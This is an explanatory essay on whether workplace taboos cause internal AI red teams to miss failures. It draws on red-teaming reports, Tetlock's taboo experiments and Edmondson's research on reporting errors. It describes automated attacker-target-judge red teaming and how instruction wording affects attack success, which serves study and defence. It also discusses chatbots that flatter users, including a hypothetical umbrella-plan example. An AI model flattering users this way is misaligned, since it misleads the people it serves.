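# Taboo Topics and Blind Spots in Internal AI Red Teaming

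## Internal red teaming and the claim about taboos

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. AI companies do this to their models before release. People, and increasingly other AI models, send a chatbot or image generator requests meant to draw out racist text, instructions for weapons, false medical advice or anything else the company would not want a customer to see. The company then tries to fix the problems they find. Internal evaluators, who are employees or contractors testing a model for the company that builds or sells it, do much of this work.

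Members of the public sometimes take only days to notice failures that a company's own evaluators missed. One proposed explanation is that workplaces have taboos, unwritten social rules that make it feel improper or risky to raise a subject, or even to consider it. Evaluators who follow these rules may never look for failures that involve taboo subjects. Whether this happens depends a good deal on what evaluators do day to day and who directs their work.

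### From war games to chatbots

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. American planners kept the colours during the Cold War, when red meant the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computer security in the 1980s, and after the attacks of September 2001 the Pentagon set up formal red teams, partly to counter groupthink among its own analysts. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, mention an older precedent, the Devil's Advocate, whom the Catholic Church appointed to argue against candidates for sainthood. In several of these cases, an institution authorised someone to say what colleagues would rather not hear. If the claim about taboos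 is right, internal AI red teams now suffer from a form of the groupthink that the Pentagon's teams were partly meant to counter.

In AI, the term "red teaming" has become loose. A US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, defined it as an organised attempt to find an AI system's "flaws and vulnerabilities" through testing, which leaves open which flaws, who looks for them and what happens afterwards. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six publicly reported exercises, surveyed the research literature, and found no agreement on scope, structure or criteria for success. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues), which draws on interviews with 26 people, points to an ambiguity in the words "attack" and "adversarial". Some practitioners mean malicious behaviour, such as breaking into a system, while others mean any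 stress test, including one for bias or factual error. Both senses appear even within the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), where one definition has testers pretending to be an adversary and another covers any search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential misuse.

The ambiguity affects the claim about taboos. When a chatbot flatters its users, there is no attacker, so an evaluator who takes "adversary" literally could overlook the flattery even if the subject is not taboo.

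Majumdar and his co-authors also complain that AI red teams mostly test a finished model, whereas older red teams questioned the assumptions behind a whole project, including whether anyone should build the thing. Those broader questions are presumably harder to put to one's employer. But companies mostly practise the narrower kind of red teaming, so anyone alleging a taboo has to find it there.

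### Who tests, and when

Some companies have dedicated red teams, and other employees do similar testing on a smaller scale while developing products. Gillespie and colleagues observe that these workers usually have secure jobs but may be unable to refuse a red-teaming assignment, and may be unable to raise concerns publicly without breaching corporate norms or a non-disclosure agreement. Their paper is an essay, not an empirical study, so it describes a plausible constraint but doesn't establish how common it is.

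Contractors also do a large share of red teaming. In an early exercise, researchers at the AI company Anthropic enlisted several hundred untrained crowdworkers and told them to "make the AI behave badly". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company still hires workers through outside platforms for adversarial testing, that it ran most of the evaluations in-house, and that external evaluators' findings contribute to its decision to launch.

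OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, though Gillespie and colleagues report that they came mainly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the branch of the industry that polices harmful content. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that internal teams generally make the first decisions about which areas to test, because they know the early results and expect certain capabilities. The invited experts can then broaden or refine the list, but they may also repeat its omissions.

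Automated systems now run a large share of red teaming tests. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the usual design, which has an attacker model, a target model and a judge model. The attacker writes a prompt, the target answers and the judge assesses the answer. In many versions the attacker then revises its prompt based on the result and tries again. A person still tells the system what to attack, so taboos can limit what gets tested even if the system has no sense of embarrassment.

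In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 190 of them automated, and then tested whether the wording of instructions affected attack success. They rewrote five sets of instructions from real exercises for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. With the attacker model and the method fixed, they launched 100 attacks per version at each of five target models, or 22,500 in all. The wording predicted how often attacks succeeded. Success rates were higher with very general or very specific descriptions of the risk than with descriptions in between. They were also higher when instructions included examples, and lower when instructions spelled out a definition of harm.

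The experiment measured how well attacks worked once somebody had named a harm, so it could not show which harms a person would have left off the list. Feffer and colleagues still seem right that instructions limit coverage, the share of relevant failure categories that a testing programme tries. If the person writing the instructions avoids a subject, a machine following them will omit it too, even though the machine has no feelings about the subject.

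Red teaming can happen at several stages before launch and may continue after release. Ahmad and colleagues describe giving red teamers a model with no safeguards, some of them or all of them. An early version is useful for learning what the model is capable of, but later training may make the findings obsolete. A late version is closer to what customers will get, but problems are harder to fix by then.

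Testing can run close to the launch date. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the company released GPT-6 Astra, described a new wave of red teaming as still under way. OpenAI had also delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers attacks by automated systems, attacks derived from internal exercises, and tests in collaboration with an outside firm, Gray Swan. Safety work can evidently delay a launch. But the main worry in this case was hacking, for which OpenAI has a written threshold and a prescribed response, so an evaluator who raises it is doing what the company asked. The delay therefore doesn't show how OpenAI would treat a failure that has no written threshold.

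### Five stages at which a failure can disappear

Singh and colleagues divide a typical exercise into four steps: assemble a group of critical thinkers, give them access, invite them to draw out bad behaviour, and analyse the results to fix the model. These steps fairly describe the exercise as a whole, but locating the effect of a taboo requires dividing what happens to a single failure into smaller steps: imagining it, testing for it, recording it, reporting it and acting on it.

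A hypothetical company is about to release an updated chatbot. The update has made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it tends to flatter or validate users even when this makes its answers less accurate or safe. If a user says they are leaving their job to sell umbrellas in a desert town, the chatbot calls the plan visionary.

First, someone on the team has to recognize that a chatbot's praise could be a failure. This may not occur to anyone, because the answer is polite, breaks no content rule, and pleases early users. Or an evaluator may begin to suspect a problem but let it go because the chatbot's warm new personality is a well-liked manager's project.

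An evaluator who thinks to check whether a model favors a user's own work still has to test for it, for example by submitting the same weak business plan twenty times, ten times as her own and ten times as a stranger's, and comparing the verdicts. She may not have time for this if she is assigned to test for weapons risks that week.

If she does run the test, she has to record the result. OpenAI usually asks its red teamers for a set format, and Ahmad and colleagues list the common elements: the prompts and responses, a category, a risk level and notes on how the tester chose that level. Our evaluator's form offers categories for violence, hate and self-harm. She can file flattery under "other" and rate it low, but then it will get little attention.

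Reporting means telling someone who can act on a concern. Workplace researchers call this "voice", and they call intentionally withholding a concern "silence". She might complain about the umbrellas over lunch but say nothing at the launch meeting. The company would then have a transcript, but nobody who could act on it would have been warned.

In the last stage, whoever controls the release decides what to do about the findings. Majumdar and his co-authors want companies to track each finding, rank it, fix it and check that the fix has broken nothing else, though they accept that a company need not address every risk its red team identifies. Managers might retrain the chatbot, postpone its release, or release it unchanged, either knowingly or because nobody went back to the findings.

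A customer who receives the flattering chatbot cannot tell whether managers overruled a warning, nobody reported a test, or nobody imagined the failure. An investigator with access to the company's files could sometimes tell, since an overruled warning probably left emails and an unreported test left a log. A failure that nobody imagined leaves no trace. Strictly speaking, it isn't a case of silence either, because nobody had a concern to withhold.

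### The argument in four premises

The claim about taboos concerns the first two stages above all. It can be set out like this:

1. Some subjects are costly to raise at work.
2. Evaluators therefore avoid testing those subjects, and do not merely avoid reporting what they find there.
3. The failures that internal testing misses before release cluster in those subjects.
4. Outsiders find these failures quickly because they are free of the rule.

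The conclusion is that taboos create blind spots. A blind spot here is a category of failure, such as flattery or racial bias, that a testing process repeatedly misses because of something built into the process, so a single embarrassing launch is not enough to count as one.

The right remedy depends on the second premise. If evaluators test awkward subjects but don't report what they find, the company needs a safer way for them to report. If they never run the tests, they have no findings to report, so the company has to change the list of tests or the people who write it.

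The first premise can be tested with surveys and interviews about what employees keep to themselves and why. Researchers have studied this extensively in other workplaces, and much of their work is about psychological safety, a team's shared belief that speaking up will not bring punishment or humiliation. But a team may discuss most things freely and still avoid two or three subjects, so the argument requires evidence about particular subjects, ideally from people who test AI models.

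For the second premise, opinions are not enough, because the premise is about what people do. The best evidence would be an experiment in which evaluators of equal skill had the same model, time and written instructions, and differed only in whether a manager had let slip that some subject was unwelcome. One would then count the failure categories that each group tried. Without an experiment, researchers could compare test logs across subjects, but they would have several rival explanations to exclude:

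- **Time.** In the 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues, some evaluators with limited time kept returning to one area of risk because harmful answers came easily there.
- **Background.** Gillespie and colleagues recall that engineers at the early social media platforms underestimated harms to women and minorities, apparently because those harms did not occur to them.
- **Inherited categories.** *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), an account of a public red-teaming exercise, reports the criticism that in-house teams favour the developer's own classification of harms over one that users might draw up.

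For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who create or evaluate collections of test prompts. They stress that choices about which harms to include decide what gets tested. In their reading of the wider field, current practice covers a narrow set of risks, namely those that are easy to measure, matter to regulators or have caused public controversy. The last group complicates the claim that taboo topics go untested, since a public controversy is often something colleagues avoid discussing. Interviews could help if researchers asked evaluators which tests they had thought of and dropped, but would reveal little about tests that never came to mind.

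The third premise is statistical and easy to get wrong. Suppose a model has 100 failures, 60 of them in taboo subjects, and evaluators miss 12 of those 60 and 8 of the other 40. They have missed one failure in five in both groups, so the taboo made no difference, even though taboo subjects account for 60 per cent of the misses. Showing that misses cluster in taboo subjects requires data on the failures evaluators caught as well as those they missed. People who do not know which failures were missed must also judge which subjects are taboo. Companies rarely publish enough for this. The organisers of only three of the six exercises in the 2024 survey had made specific examples of harmful behaviour public. The count also leaves out failures that nobody has found yet, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low.

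The fourth premise combines a fact about speed with a claim about its cause. The speed can be checked against the known dates of the incidents people usually have in mind, such as the flattering update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025 and the historical images from Google's Gemini in 2024. The cause is harder to establish because outsiders differ from insiders in many ways besides their freedom from an employer's unwritten rules, including their number. A fair comparison would hold numbers, access and hours equal, for instance by giving the model to a rival company's red team of the same size and training. If that team found in an afternoon what the internal team had missed in a month, the result would strongly support the taboo explanation, although the test would not detect a taboo shared by the whole industry.

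## What counts as a taboo, and what only looks like one

All four premises depend on identifying which subjects are taboo, and the word is easy to apply too broadly. If it covers every test that a company didn't run, the claim about taboos becomes true by definition. Companies leave tests undone for at least four other reasons: the law forbids the test, someone with authority has decided in writing to exclude the subject, nobody knows the failure is possible, or the team runs out of time. A taboo can look like any of these, so telling them apart takes some work.

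### An unwritten rule about a subject

A taboo is an unwritten social rule against raising or considering a subject. "Unwritten" excludes laws and planning documents, which an employee can look up, quote and argue with. "Social" means that other people enforce the rule, perhaps through disapproval or a bad performance review, or that the evaluator expects them to. An evaluator who skips violent prompts because gore makes her ill has a private aversion, and a colleague who can tolerate gore could take over. The rule must also concern a subject, so a team's refusal to run any test longer than a day doesn't count, because that rule is about effort.

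Workplace taboos can differ from those of wider society. Red teamers routinely ask chatbots for racist jokes and obscene stories, but they may find it much harder to ask whether the chief executive's favourite feature is harming users.

The penalty for breaking a taboo can be practical, such as damage to one's career. Employees hold assumptions about when speaking up is risky, which researchers call implicit voice theories. The penalty can also be moral, when asking a question seems to reveal something bad about the person asking. In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock give the example of asking people how much money their children are worth, which people find offensive as well as hard to answer. A moral penalty bears more directly on the second premise, because it could put an evaluator off an idea before she has any finding to report.

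A taboo doesn't have to be absolute. Bet On It's *Tetlock and Taboo* quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's account of a taboo in the original Polynesian sense, which involves an unreasoning aversion, extreme resistance to change, and contamination of anyone associated with a violation. Tetlock's own research suggests something milder. Most people oppose a market in human organs, but many soften once convinced that it would save lives and that the poor would get help buying organs and would not have to sell their own. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports more generally that people often give way when someone reframes a shocking trade-off as routine or tragic. A good argument could overcome a workplace taboo of this kind, but somebody would first have to raise the subject.

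### Experiments with forbidden statistics

Keeping quiet about a subject is different from avoiding thinking about it. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) report experiments that bear on the difference, including two on what they call "forbidden base rates". A base rate is the frequency of something in a group, such as the share of houses in a town that burn down each year. A base rate is forbidden if a strict statistician would use it without hesitation but doing so would deeply offend a political or religious community.

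Participants first answered questions about race relations, such as whether Black Americans had received less than they deserved in recent years. The researchers used the answers to sort participants into racial liberals, moderates and conservatives.

In the first of the two experiments, 199 undergraduates read about an insurance executive deciding whether to sell home policies in six towns. Fires or break-ins damaged 10 per cent of houses each year in three towns and less than 1 per cent in the other three. Some students also read that the risky towns were 85 per cent Black and the safer ones 85 per cent White. Others read nothing about race, and a group added later read that the risky towns were mostly White.

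The students then rated policies on nine-point scales. Liberals who believed the risky towns were mostly Black rated charging the same price everywhere at 6.6 on average. The next highest average was 4.9, from moderates with the same information. These liberals were no more likely than others to dispute the accuracy of the figures, but they argued that the company should not use the figures even if they were true.

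In the other experiment, 330 participants played insurance agents in Columbus, Ohio. The company's accountants told them that a fair profit required premiums of $1,000 in the neighbourhoods with the most fires, $200 in a middle group and $100 in the safest, or a flat $430 for everyone. Participants set a price for a homeowner in the riskiest area. Some of them then learned that this area was 70 per cent Black and the safest was 10 per cent Black.

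When these participants could revise their price, 27 of 52 liberals lowered it, compared with 9 of 40 moderates and 2 of 48 conservatives. Liberals cut their price by $190 on average and everyone else by $22. Liberals who had learned about the racial link also reported more interest in attending a rally for racial equality and events such as an African American art show. They scored 13.8 out of 18 on these two questions combined, while liberals who had learned nothing about race scored 10.6. Tetlock and colleagues call this "moral cleansing", an effort to reaffirm one's values after feeling tainted. The effect was just as strong among participants who had already had the chance to revise their price.

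Many of these participants changed their original price when they could have kept it and avoided the topic, so the taboo affected their judgment as well as what they said. They had used the accountants' table in good faith, and nobody had accused them of anything.

They had at least used the forbidden statistic, but another experiment in the series shows an effect from merely reading a forbidden idea. 225 undergraduates judged either "what if" claims about the life of Jesus or secular claims with the same logic. One religious claim was that if Joseph had not believed that Mary conceived through the Holy Ghost, Jesus would have grown up without a father's influence and with a different personality. Christian fundamentalists rejected the religious claims most strongly but had no special objection to the secular ones. After reading the religious claims, they were also the most likely to plan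 more support for religious causes in the coming year. Tetlock and colleagues call this the "mere contemplation effect". If people can feel tainted by an idea they reject, an evaluator has a motive to drop the idea before testing it.

The series also suggests that observers punish deliberation. Participants who read about a hospital administrator choosing between money and a child's life thought less of an administrator who saved the child after long thought than of one who did so at once. Red teaming requires dwelling on unpleasant possibilities, and it leaves a record, such as two hundred prompts about a sensitive subject, that shows others the evaluator has been thinking about it for some time.

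Applying these results to AI companies means going beyond the evidence in several ways. The experimenters supplied every forbidden idea, so the studies did not test whether a taboo stops people from coming up with one. The cleansing scores measured what participants said they intended to do. In the study of the six towns, students knew that the experimenter might well ask them to justify their answers, which makes it hard to separate private discomfort from concern about appearances. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two would require additional methods.

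Using a fact is also different from looking for one. The liberals had a moral reason for not charging Black neighbourhoods more, and someone with the same values might be especially keen to find out whether an AI model charges them more. Red teamers also have permission that the students lacked, since their employer pays them to look for problems.

In a later study, *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others* (2019), the psychologists Jack Cao, Max Kleiman-Weiner and Mahzarin Banaji found that participants criticised someone for using group statistics to judge individuals, yet made the same judgment themselves. The participants could evidently think with a forbidden statistic, so their disapproval of others looks more like a rule about what people may be seen to do. The laboratory evidence therefore makes it plausible that a taboo could discourage an evaluator from pursuing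 an idea, but it doesn't show how often this happens among people whose job is to pursue such ideas.

### When the law forbids the test

Companies often avoid testing directly whether their models can produce images of child sexual abuse, because a successful test would create an illegal image. This looks like a taboo because the subject is among the most disturbing a red team could face.

In the UK, making, possessing or distributing child sexual abuse images is a crime even when a computer generated them, according to the Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. In Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), a minister warned that testers could be prosecuted for images created during testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, writes in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that developers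 therefore could not test their models directly, so most relied on "indirect and imperfect methods".

Parliament has begun to change this. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* came into force on 29 June 2026 and lets the Secretary of State make regulations that create a legal defence for authorised testers. The defence would cover people checking whether a technology can produce prohibited material, or was built or adapted to do so. The government can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it and withdraw it. But the section does not protect a company that tests before the regulations exist or without an authorisation.

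The United States has no federal equivalent. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reports that some states, including Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their own laws, but that these exemptions do not protect testers from stricter federal laws. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (April 2026) was still calling for states to protect good-faith red teaming and for clear federal protection for tests involving images.

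Indirect methods can miss things. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology, suggests that a model able to depict both children and nude adults can probably combine them. Developers might try to remove one of these abilities by filtering the training data. But Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani that her team had removed about 94 per cent of the training data for a concept, such as images of children, and could still get the model to produce a child wearing glasses. The law therefore leaves a gap in coverage that would exist even if everyone involved discussed the subject freely.

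People in the field do discuss red teaming for child sexual exploitation, up to a point. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told the journalist Mithani that the organisation would do more of it if it could but holds back "because there's so much uncertainty around which parts of this are risky". An evaluator obeying a taboo would find it harder to give her reason, even to a colleague. But Mithani notes that few companies talk publicly about this kind of testing, possibly because they fear legal trouble. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that in-house experts do it but did not explain how.

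A legal bar may also encourage something closer to a taboo. If lawyers have warned a team away from generating images, its members might also start avoiding permitted tests, such as whether a chatbot recognises that an adult is grooming a child. Checking for this would mean comparing what the lawyers prohibited with what the team stopped doing. Even without such avoidance, ordinary methods may fall short. *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, by Kale, Portnoff and other researchers at Thorn and Carnegie Mellon, argues that existing safety research makes assumptions that do not fit the legal and ethical limits on this work.

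Nuclear weapons raise a different legal problem. The US Atomic Energy Act restricts information about weapon design to people with a security clearance. An uncleared evaluator can ask a chatbot how to build a warhead, but she may have no lawful way to check whether the answer would work. According to its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic left nuclear and radiological testing to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal agency responsible for the country's warheads, whose evaluators had the clearance to do it.

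### Scope, ignorance and the calendar

A written decision on scope should name the subjects it excludes. If a plan lists violence, fraud and medical errors as subjects to test but omits flattery, readers can't tell whether anyone considered it. If the plan lists flattery as another team's responsibility, an evaluator can ask that team whether it has done the work. A taboo among the staff who write the plan could lead them to omit a subject, and everyone who later followed the plan would have a respectable reason for leaving it out.

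Ignorance is the most likely explanation when a failure is new or affects people unlike the testers, as happened at the early social media platforms. A team that is only ignorant should respond with interest when someone points out the failure. But after a few years, ignorance and taboo can be hard to tell apart. If experienced staff never mention a subject, new recruits won't learn that it is a problem, and they will honestly tell an interviewer that it never crossed their minds.

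Red teams are almost always short of time, so lack of time is a convenient excuse for skipping a subject. A good explanation also has to account for why the team skipped that subject rather than another. A team with two days left would normally drop tests that are slow or concern minor harms. If it drops a twenty-minute test for a serious harm and keeps a slower test for a trivial one, lack of time explains very little of that choice.

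### The correction that nobody checks

A team that has fixed one bias may never ask whether its fix created the opposite one. For example, suppose a company uses an AI model to score job applications out of 100. Testers submit 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except that one has a woman's name and the other a man's. The women score 4 points lower on average, so the company retrains the model. The testers run the pairs again to check whether women still score lower. They don't, so the testers end the investigation. But they would have done the same if women now scored 6 points higher than equally qualified men.

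The testers already have the number that would settle the matter, and they only need to check its size and sign. Neither a lack of time nor the law prevents them from doing so.

Ignorance is still a possible explanation, because someone may have learned to think of bias as running in one direction. But developers commonly check whether training a model to refuse harmful requests has made it refuse harmless ones too. A team that does this understands that a correction can go too far, so ignorance is a weaker explanation if the team never checks whether its corrections for bias have gone too far.

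A taboo would explain the difference if asking about an over-correction sounded like opposing the original correction. The insurance experiments give this some support. Liberals favoured equal prices more strongly when the risky towns were mostly Black than when they were mostly White, although the risks were the same. Evaluators with similar instincts might investigate unfairness to one group more readily than unfairness to another. But the students in these experiments were judging an executive's prices, and a professional tester comparing two averages may not feel the same reluctance.

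The team may also have a reason it is willing to defend. It could believe that a bias against a group with a long history of discrimination does more harm than an equal bias favouring the group, and that a small bias of the latter kind is acceptable. If a manager writes this down, it is a decision on scope that critics can dispute. But this reason cannot justify leaving the bias unmeasured, because the team needs to know whether it is small.

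### Whether to test for AI welfare

AI welfare is harder to classify because people disagree about whether there is anything to test, since it is unclear whether an AI model could have experiences or interests that matter morally for its own sake. An evaluator who took this possibility seriously might look for consistent signs of distress, or see which tasks a model avoids when it has a choice. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 included an assessment along these lines.

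Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. In August 2025 the company nonetheless gave two of them, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users. The argument for testing despite this uncertainty is that if models have welfare, companies could be mistreating them on an enormous scale, and looking for signs of welfare takes comparatively few resources.

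In a 2025 essay on seemingly conscious AI, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, calls research on model welfare premature and dangerous. He argues that companies should not build models that appear to have feelings. On this view, welfare tests could do harm by encouraging people to believe that models have feelings when they don't.

Sceptics can also point out that models learn from vast amounts of human writing, much of it about pain and fear, so a model could describe suffering convincingly without having any. A flattery test can establish that a chatbot praised a bad business plan, but if a model avoids certain tasks in a welfare test, people will still disagree about whether that matters. This weakens the case for treating welfare results as proof, though it seems a poor reason not to collect them, because researchers would need such data to find out which signs of suffering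 are just imitation.

Suppose a company runs no welfare tests. If its leaders have concluded that there is nothing to test for, and employees can challenge them without penalty, the company has made a decision about scope. The leaders may be wrong about consciousness, but that doesn't make their decision a taboo. If several evaluators think the tests are worthwhile but none proposes them for fear of ridicule, the company has a taboo, even if its leaders would have rejected the proposal on its merits.

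A leader's firm public position can be open to argument in principle and still discourage junior staff from arguing against it. Suleyman's statements are not evidence that this happens at Microsoft. At a company that takes AI welfare seriously, the risky remark might instead be that its welfare tests measure nothing.

### Questions for an investigator

An investigator who wants to know why a company never ran a particular test could ask the following:

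1. **Did anyone think of the test?** Notes, draft plans and private messages may show that somebody proposed it and then dropped it. If they show nothing, ignorance is the natural explanation, although a taboo strong enough to stop the thought would leave the same empty record.

2. **Can the people involved point to the obstacle?** A legal bar should have a statute or a lawyer's advice behind it, and a decision on scope should have a document and an owner. The investigator should check that these cover the test in question, since people can cite a real rule for more than it forbids.

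3. **What does the team do with similar subjects?** The comparison should involve a test of about the same cost, difficulty and importance. A team short of time will neglect both subjects about equally.

4. **What happens when the obstacle goes away?** The company could supply an extra week, a legal authorisation or a clear description of the failure. If the test still doesn't happen, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

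5. **Does the answer depend on who is listening?** The law and the number of hours in a week stay the same when a manager leaves the room. If evaluators propose a test anonymously but never in a meeting, they are probably worried about how other people will react. Managers could then invite proposals on that subject by name and see whether anyone runs the test.

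## What research on silence at work shows

Researchers have studied for decades whether employees say different things depending on who is listening. Most of this research was done in hospitals, factories and offices, so it applies to AI red teams only by analogy. Even so, the hospital research gives reason to be careful about judging a red team by how many problems it reports.

### Eight hospital units

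Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, expected well-led hospital units to have fewer drug errors than badly led ones. Her paper opens with a nurse who checked on a heart-surgery patient and found a bag of lidocaine hanging instead of heparin. The patient had arrived more than 24 hours earlier, and at least six professionals had shared responsibility for the patient before anyone noticed the error. Edmondson thought failing to notice a colleague's mistake mattered as much as making one, and she wanted to know whether some teams were better at catching mistakes.

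Trained medical investigators spent six months counting drug errors in eight randomly chosen units at two urban teaching hospitals. They read patients' charts every day, dropped in on the units and collected confidential written reports from staff. Separately, Edmondson sent a survey about leadership and teamwork to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 replied.

Error rates in the eight units ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days (a patient day is one patient in the unit for one day). Units with higher rates tended to have staff who thought well of their nurse manager. The error rate correlated at .74 with ratings of the manager's coaching, .74 with the quality of relationships in the unit, and .76 with how well staff thought the unit performed. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings of the units matched exactly, and 0 that they were unrelated.

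Edmondson proposed that units with good managers recorded more mistakes because their staff were more willing to report them, not because they made more. Some details of the data fit her explanation. The correlation with coaching was .79 for errors that investigators knew about only because staff had volunteered them, but only .31 for errors that also showed up in the charts. Harmful drug reactions that nobody could have prevented, and that nobody had a reason to hide, showed no relationship with leadership. Sicker patients in the better-led units did not explain the relationship either, since adjusting for severity of illness made it slightly stronger.

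A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error counts, observed the eight units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, though one unit clearly didn't fit the pattern. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial". Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* adds that managers of the punitive units tended to wear business suits, while managers of the open ones often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes.

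The study covered only eight units, so a correlation of .74 is roughly compatible with a true value anywhere from just above zero to about .95, and the gap between .79 and .31 could also be chance. The survey questions most directly about reporting mistakes had weaker correlations with the error rate, .55 and .44, and neither was statistically significant. Edmondson acknowledges that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors somebody detected. Her study is therefore stronger evidence that a low error count can mislead than it is that fear caused the low counts in these units.

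### How a frightened team can look safer

Edmondson's explanation can be written as a multiplication. The number of errors on record equals the number made, times the share that staff notice, times the share of those that they report. Here are two hospital units with invented numbers:

| Unit | Errors made | Share noticed | Share of noticed errors reported | Errors on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
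| Open | 40 | 75% | 80% | 24 |
| Frightened | 60 | 50% | 20% | 6 |

The frightened unit made 50% more errors than the open one, but its record shows only 6, compared with 24 for the open unit. Staff in each unit noticed 30 errors, so the difference in recorded errors comes entirely from what staff did after noticing them. A hospital that gave bonuses for low error counts would reward the frightened unit and give its staff another reason to keep quiet.

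In red teaming, the number of findings that reach a manager also depends on the share of failures the team tests for. A nurse can give the wrong drug whether or not anybody is looking for errors, but a chatbot's flattery won't show up in testing unless someone sends a prompt likely to elicit it.

Suppose two red teams test identical models that each have 200 failures, and both teams recognise every failure their tests expose. The secretive team tests for 120 of the failures but reports only a quarter of what it finds. The narrow team tests for only 30 and reports them all. Managers receive 30 findings from each team. If the company introduced a perfectly safe way to report, the secretive team would report 120 findings and the narrow team would still report 30.

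The claim about taboos predicts teams that test too few topics, whereas Edmondson's explanation of the hospital data describes teams that withhold what they find. The company cannot tell the two apart by counting reports, or by asking staff whether they feel free to report what they find, since members of a team that tests too few topics could truthfully say yes. It would need to compare the reports with the test logs.

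A long list of findings doesn't show that a team is healthy either, because a model with many failures will also produce one. *Psychological safety and patient safety* (Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine studies that compared psychological safety in healthcare teams with objective outcomes such as reported errors, infections and use of checklists. Only five found a significant relationship, and the review reached no clear conclusion. Two found fewer reported errors where psychological safety was higher, the reverse of what Edmondson's explanation would suggest. The psychologically safer teams may have learned from earlier mistakes and now made fewer, but the error counts alone can't confirm that.

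In another of the nine studies, in a radiation oncology department, doctors felt safer than other staff but were less likely to use the incident reporting system. People can evidently feel free to speak and still not file a report. In *Understanding Error Culture in Veterinary Medicine*, a survey of veterinary support staff in German-speaking countries, more than 60 per cent said they felt safe raising errors, but about one in six said they actively concealed them.

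### Psychological safety beyond hospitals

Three years after the hospital study, Edmondson defined the idea of a climate of openness and introduced a questionnaire to measure it. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, surveyed 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer. In her account, psychological safety applies to any social risk within the team, such as admitting a mistake or asking a question that might sound stupid. She distinguished it from cohesiveness, because members of a close team may suppress disagreement to protect the friendship. A red team whose members like each other and strongly want the launch to succeed could be cohesive without being psychologically safe.

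In Edmondson's study, psychological safety accounted for 63 per cent of the variation between teams in how much learning behaviour, such as asking for help or experimenting, their members reported. When managers from outside the team rated that behaviour, the figure was 35 per cent. The lower figure is probably the better guide, since people who feel good about their team may rate it highly on everything, but it is still substantial. Other factors, such as company support and coaching by the team's leader, explained little more once Edmondson controlled for psychological safety.

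In the survey, a publications team scored 3.9 for psychological safety, while two others with the same design and resources scored 5.0 and 5.9. In an interview, a member of the lowest-scoring team said its leader did not want to know when things were going badly. Edmondson warns that her data cannot establish causation because she studied a single company at one point in time.

Later researchers repeated the work in many other places. *Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017) combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people and nearly 5,000 groups. For individuals, psychological safety correlated at .62 with learning behaviour, .52 with sharing information and .31 with voice, or speaking up. This last link is moderate, and plenty of people speak up when they feel unsafe or stay quiet when they don't.

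In their analysis, the correlation between psychological safety and task performance also depended on how performance was measured. It was .40 when somebody gave an opinion of the performance, but only .07 when researchers used an objective measure. The field relies heavily on opinion. *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety* (Liu and colleagues, 2024) covers 217 studies, all of which measured psychological safety by asking people about it rather than by observing behaviour.

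### Five beliefs that keep people quiet

Someone can work for an open-minded manager and still believe that speaking up is unwise, having learned this from a parent, a teacher or a previous boss. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, investigated such beliefs in four studies. They began with interviews at a large corporation, where employees were reluctant to raise even suggestions that would have helped the company. A survey then checked whether people elsewhere held the same beliefs, and the last two studies developed questionnaires for five of them:

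- Criticising a product or process will offend the person who created it or runs it.
- An employee needs solid data or a solution before speaking up.
- Raising a problem in front of the boss's own superiors makes the boss look bad.
- The boss should hear about a problem in private before anyone mentions it to the group.
- Pointing out problems harms a person's career.

These are the implicit voice theories mentioned earlier. Detert and Edmondson found that they were common and helped predict silence even after controlling for personality, attitudes and working conditions.

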